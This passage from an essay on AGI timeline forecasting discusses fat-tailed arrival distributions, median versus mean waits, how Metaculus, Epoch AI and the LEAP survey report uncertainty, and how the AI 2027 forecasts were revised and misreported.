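The practical objection to single point forecasts still holds. If g is uniform between 1.2 and 1.8, the median is still 8 years, but AGI is certain to arrive between 6.7 and 10 years from now. Someone who hears "8 years" can't tell this forecast from the one with a 10% chance of waiting more than 40. Ord makes the same complaint in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He suspects that people often disagree about AI timelines because they are describing different parts of similar distributions. Those worried about AI talk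 about the next few years because an early arrival would matter so much, while more conservative people talk about the years they think likelier. The original example gives a 20% chance of arrival within five years and a 20% chance of waiting more than twenty, so two people with the same forecast could quote different figures from it.

A harder problem is finding data to base these numbers on. Cirillo and Taleb estimated a tail from 72 epidemics, and critics still found the data too thin. AGI has never arrived, so extreme value theory has no data to use. Davidson instead relied on comparisons, including one with 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, which had a median completion time of 75 years. He called all his arguments from such comparisons fairly weak, and thought other people could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

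The median isn't estimated from a sample either. But a forecaster can base it on observations, such as recent rates of progress, and revise it when those change. Near the centre of the distribution, a moderate mistake about the rate produces a moderate mistake about the date. The far tail depends on growth rates so low that nobody will be able to estimate them until progress has been slow for a long time.

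### Early arrival and late arrival

If the median forecast for AGI is 8 years away, AGI can arrive at most 8 years early, but it can arrive centuries late. The large errors are therefore all late arrivals, but these are rarely the errors that matter most. A government that prepares for AGI in 2034 and gets it in 2060 has wasted some money and perhaps some credibility. If AGI arrives in 2028 instead, the government has lost most of its time to prepare.

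An infinite mean wait matters little to a planner who discounts the future. Suppose AGI will bring a benefit of fixed size and the planner discounts at 3% a year. In the doubling example, where the mean wait is infinite, the benefit is now worth about 69% of its full size, and waits of more than a century account for less than a thousandth of that value. The infinite mean does matter to someone who doesn't discount and who thinks each year of delay does the same harm, for instance because people go on dying of diseases that AGI would cure. For that person the expected harm from delay is infinite, at least if they ignore the chance that medicine will find the cures without AGI.

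The same skewed shape can also put more probability on very early dates. Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen proposed a power law in 2013 for the time until researchers can see how much further progress AGI needs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's notice *New Paper* quotes their conclusion that such a distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a less skewed one with the same median. For example, if the chance of waiting more than t years is 20/(20 + t), the median is 20 years and the chance of arrival within two years is 9%. With a bell curve that has the same median and a standard deviation of 7 years, that chance is 0.5%.

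Taleb and colleagues use the term "delay fallacy" for the argument that decisions should wait because waiting will bring more knowledge. Ord also rejects waiting, because he expects us to remain uncertain about when AI will arrive until it is here. But he doesn't conclude that everyone should plan for the earliest dates. The chance that AI arrives first might halve the expected value of a five-year project, but that project would still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one.

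Taleb's argument applies most directly to the effects of AI's arrival. The harm or benefit could range over many orders of magnitude, as pandemic deaths do. "AGI by 2030" is a good binary forecast, which anyone can score once people agree on what counts as AGI. But as with P_K and G_K in the dispute with Tetlock, its probability doesn't measure the expected harm. Two people could both say 20% while one expects a profitable office technology and the other sees a serious chance of human extinction.

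Experts do give AI this kind of range. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8 (electricity), 24% to level 9 (agriculture) and 11% to level 10 (the rise of humans). If each level meant ten times the impact of the one below, level 10 would account for about 80% of the expected impact across these three levels. The tenfold step is only an assumption, but with any similar step, most of the expected impact lies in outcomes the experts think fairly unlikely. A better estimate of the arrival date would do little to narrow down those outcomes.

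### The chance that it never comes

Unlike an epidemic, which always has a death toll, AGI may never arrive. Any positive probability that it never does makes the mean wait infinite, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Davidson gave an initial probability of 10% to AGI being impossible, so his mean would have been infinite even without the power law. A median still exists if the chance that AGI never arrives is below one half, but the calculation has to include that chance, which headlines often leave out.

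The same LEAP survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional by 2025 standards on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median year was 2047.

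The Forecasting Research Institute put the result under a heading that gives a median forecast of AGI by 2050. But that is the median only if AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying by 80% gives these rough overall chances:

| By | Chance if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall median is the year by which the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, since 80% of 62.5% is 50%. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 gives about 2057, seven years after the headline date.

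These figures are approximate because the survey reports medians across experts, and multiplying two medians can give a different result from multiplying each expert's answers and then taking the median. Suppose three experts give chances of 99%, 80% and 50% that AGI comes before 2100, and chances of 50%, 90% and 20% that, if it does, it comes by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's two answers gives about 50%, 72% and 10%, with a median of about 50%. An exact figure would require each expert's pair of answers.

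Still, asking for the two parts separately is a sensible way to handle a tail that nobody can estimate. Conditioning on arrival before 2100 limits the wait to less than 75 years, so the conditional mean is finite. The remaining 20% covers every later date as well as "never", so forecasters don't have to say whether AI would arrive in 2150 or 5000.

The question also asks when most of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which may not be when it first exists. Agreement could come years late if a company keeps its best system to itself or charges too much for it. Experts may also keep disputing what counts as AGI. Ord's essay for Forethought mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* that argued the leading AI systems of the time already qualified. Two months later, the panel's median year for agreement was still 24 years away.

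## How AI forecasters report uncertainty, and how they have fared

Metaculus, its users and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, do not appear to have replied directly to Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo. But they face the same problem in practice, because they collect or compile whole distributions of dates and most readers hear only one year.

### What a Metaculus date contains

A forecaster on Metaculus answers a date question by drawing a probability curve over a range of dates. The curve can combine up to four bell curves with different weights, so someone who expects AGI either within three years or after a long stall can draw a curve with two peaks. Metaculus then publishes a median across forecasters.

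In early December 2026, the "current estimate" for Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030, from about 1,900 forecasters. In late October, Metaculus gave a median of 8 November 2030 and an interquartile range of March 2028 to October 2036, so forecasters put a quarter of the probability after October 2036.

In February 2025 the Metaculus median was 4 April 2030, eleven days from the latest one. In the 22 months between those two forecasts, the median moved to February 2033, which it had reached by June 2026, and then came back. The gap between the quartiles also narrowed, from about eleven and a half years in February 2025 to eight and a half in October 2026.

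Single dates are also awkward to combine, because the medians of skewed distributions don't generally add. In October the Metaculus median for "weakly general" AI, an easier milestone than general AI, was September 2027, and the median wait from there to superintelligence was 28 months. Adding the two puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median for general AI. Both distributions are skewed towards long waits, however, and if the two waits are independent and have roughly the published quartiles, the median for superintelligence is about 2032.

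Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the basic score for a date as

ln f(x),

where f(x) is the probability density that the forecaster placed on the date x when the event happens. Metaculus first adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every curve. A forecaster who spread the probability evenly over the range would score about 0, and one who had ruled out the true date would score ln 0.01, or about −4.6. Nobody can do worse than that, so Taleb's complaint that tournaments limit a forecaster's losses applies here too.

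The question's range ends in December 2199. If AGI arrives later, the score depends only on the total probability placed after that date, which was 1.7% in February 2025. Metaculus' *Numerical question updates* explains that a forecast earns the same points for every date past an open bound, and that these dates can be considered "never". As with LEAP's cutoff at 2100, forecasters don't have to describe the far tail, so a tail index can't be estimated from their answers.

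Because the question's range is so long, forecasters have few points to gain from getting AGI right. Metaculus averages scores over a question's whole scheduled life and counts the time after an early resolution as zero, which stops people from gaming the timing. This question opened in August 2020, so if AGI arrives in April 2030, even a forecast that had stood since the opening day would count for only about a twentieth of the average.

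### Combining forecasts that disagree

In 2023 Epoch AI reviewed ten forecasts of AGI or "transformative" AI. Five came from explicit models and five from the judgment of individuals, survey respondents or forecasting groups. Epoch's staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it. The forecasts are now out of date, but the review shows how much a combined forecast can depend on the method used to combine them.

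| Forecast | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model | 2031 | 2052 | after 2100 |
| Davidson's semi-informative priors | 2044 | after 2100 | after 2100 |
| Five models combined | 2032 | 2089 | 3022 |
| Five judgment-based forecasts combined | 2025 | 2045 | 2107 |

Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, estimated how much computing power AGI would need by comparing it with brains and evolution. Her model had half the weight in an average of five models. Davidson's model had 28% of the weight and gave an 80% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2100. His model alone therefore put about 22% of the averaged probability after 2100, so the date by which AGI is 90% likely to arrive falls in the next century, whatever the other four models' forecasts.

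Epoch averaged the models' probabilities directly, but for the judgment-based forecasts it took the geometric mean of the odds. If two forecasters give AGI a 50% and a 1% chance by some date, the plain average is 25.5%. The geometric mean of their odds, 1 to 1 and 1 to 99, is about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9%. Epoch warned that the combined dates were sensitive to the staff's weights and even more sensitive to the method. It also filled gaps in the data by fitting gamma distributions, which don't have power-law tails, so a date like 3022 deserves little trust.

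### Ord's case against naming a year

The argument in AI forecasting closest to Taleb's is Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, although Ord starts from disagreement among experts rather than fat tails. He thinks well-informed people disagree too much about AI for anyone to justify a narrow range of dates. A forecaster who gives a narrow range must assume that equally capable colleagues are almost certainly wrong. How broad the range should be depends on whom one counts as equally capable. Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

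Ord adds that the experts' own forecasts are broad. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is known for expecting powerful AI soon. In early 2026 his probability distribution for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord converts this into US presidential terms, with a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two in three chance of being wrong.

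Ord expects most people to hear "four years" as "between three and five". If AI hasn't arrived by a named year, they may also dismiss everyone who mentioned that year. When a reader asked what to tell friends who don't think in distributions, he suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI arriving before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. This is nearly as short as a single date, but it also conveys the forecasters' uncertainty.

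One commenter accepted the broad distribution but still thought most people should work on short timelines, because if AI comes soon, fewer people will have worked on the risks, the danger is probably greater, and plans can be more concrete. The commenter also expected work aimed at early arrival to be useful if AI comes late more often than the reverse. On this view, the effort each scenario deserves depends on its probability multiplied by how much the effort achieves. If early arrival has a 25% chance and work on it does four times as much good as work on later arrival, it deserves more effort, even though later arrival has a 75% chance. Ord accepts that neglect makes work now more valuable, but thinks people already working on AI risk may be underrating projects that take five years or more, a disagreement that a better median forecast would not settle.

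### How a likely year became a prediction

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how AI systems might take over AI research in 2027 and soon surpass people. The authors chose 2027 as their modal, or most likely, year. Their medians were later: 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers might think of the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one.

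The year 2027 was partly left over from an early draft. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the scenario's pace was close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, and that the median had moved later by publication.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project released a new model that gave later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, which first ran in the *Guardian*, reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his timeline. The *Independent* also presented the new dates as a revised prediction. The group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that it had never been confident about 2027. The newspapers had compared its old mode (the single most likely year) with the new model's output at median settings, and had mistaken Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's.

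The same post lists the two men's median dates for AGI over the years, some of them reconstructed from other forecasts:

| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The reporters were right that both men had moved their dates back, but they got the size of the change wrong. Going from a mode of 2027 to a median of December 2030 looks like a delay of almost four years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by only about two and a half. The authors deserve some of the blame, because they put a year in the title, didn't add a note about the mode until November 2025, and, as they admit, had not displayed their old medians very prominently.

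Writing a scenario one period at a time, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors did, can also make its dates too early. Suppose that progress to AGI takes ten stages, and that each lasts a year on average with an exponential distribution. The most likely length of each stage is zero, but the most likely total is nine years. An author who picked the most likely length for every stage would therefore date AGI far too early, even though each choice looked reasonable. These authors could check their story against an overall forecast, which limits the problem.

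### An outcome the model had put below 4%

The forecasts soon moved the other way. In November 2026 METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Their model forecasts, published less than three months earlier, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%, even under Kokotajlo's assumptions, which were the most aggressive of any author's.

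All the update's forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

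Taleb wrote in 2020 that science is about understanding properties, which single points can sometimes test. This seems to be such a case, although one miss can't show that a model's tails are wrong in general. A sound model that makes 20 independent forecasts has a 56% chance of at least one outcome in a 4% tail. How much this miss should count depends on what else could explain it. Suppose someone was 90% sure of the model, which gave the observed speed-up a 4% chance, and a plausible rival would have given it a 30% chance. Their confidence in the model should fall to about 55%. If they had begun at 50%, it should fall to about 12%.

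AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gave dates for full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor's, largely because the project expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In August 2026 the project reported that its modelling and evidence had improved and that it felt "somewhat more confident". But the miss was in the expected speed-up, the main reason the dates had moved back. However, METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and the miss would be much smaller at the low end.

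This is evidence about the early tail, not about the power-law tail of long waits. In April 2025 Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the 2027 and 2028 given by two versions of the model, partly because he thought the model might be wrong. But a faulty model can also give dates that are too late. By January 2026 his dates were later than the model's for automated coding and earlier for AI that beats top experts.

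For one of the new forecasts, the forecasters kept only the simulated runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman researcher. This is a sensible way to use new evidence if the model was right and only its typical settings were wrong. If the model left something out, the remaining runs may match November's speed-up by accident and be wrong about what comes next. The forecasters explored several explanations and reached no strong conclusion. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, so the case for 2027 doesn't depend on the filtered model alone, though most of these methods use the same recent acceleration.

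The AI Futures Project responded by calling for a pause or a substantial slowing of frontier AI development. If governments or companies agree, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right, since it assumes that they don't. In its earlier *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the group advised people to look for plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, including short timelines, which is advice that doesn't depend on 2027 being right. But according to the update's subtitle, the intelligence explosion will probably happen "in 2027 After All", which invites the same misreading as before.

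### The record so far

Users of forecasting sites have long argued about whether good short-run results are a reason to trust forecasts about AGI. In one exchange, a sceptic said that nobody had shown crowd forecasts to be valid over such long periods, least of all for something with no base rate. Another user replied that Metaculus was still a better guide than social media or a newspaper column. The sceptic answered that if all of them were noise, they were equally worthless. A comment on *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* noted that accuracy five years before the answer was known could so far be measured on only eight questions. Alexander raises the same issue for AI forecasters, which succeed on ordinary questions but may do worse on other kinds.

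A survey about 2025 shows why short-run results don't settle the matter. Epoch AI compared the median answers of 421 forecasters with what happened. Half of the forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They predicted a top score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, and the actual top score was 40.7%. They overestimated the top score on one software benchmark (88% against an actual 80.9%) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity one (62% against 82%). They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share.

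Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they differ on how much the benchmarks matter. Epoch draws a similar lesson and wants forecasters to collect more data on AI's effects outside the laboratory.

Longer-range forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too slow. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which ended shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2030 that AGI existed, a 21% chance by 2050, and a 75% chance by 2100. Those forecasts can't be scored yet. Superforecasters also expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and AI specialists expected it in 2030. AI systems reached gold-medal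 standard in July 2025, about three years after the tournament instead of the thirteen that superforecasters had expected.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that forecasts erred in the same direction over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but it could by April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. Advances they promised in six months tended to take six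 to 18 months.

These misses are less independent than they look, since maths scores, task lengths and revenue all rose faster than expected partly because AI in general improved faster. A dozen misses in the same direction may therefore amount to only one or two surprises. Todd's account of his errors fits this. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue or fall back to the older trend, and he often chose a number halfway between. The faster trend continued. His halfway figures were a reasonable summary of his uncertainty, but they described a rate of progress that neither trend implied. A forecast with two peaks, one for each trend, would have shown what he believed.

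Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.
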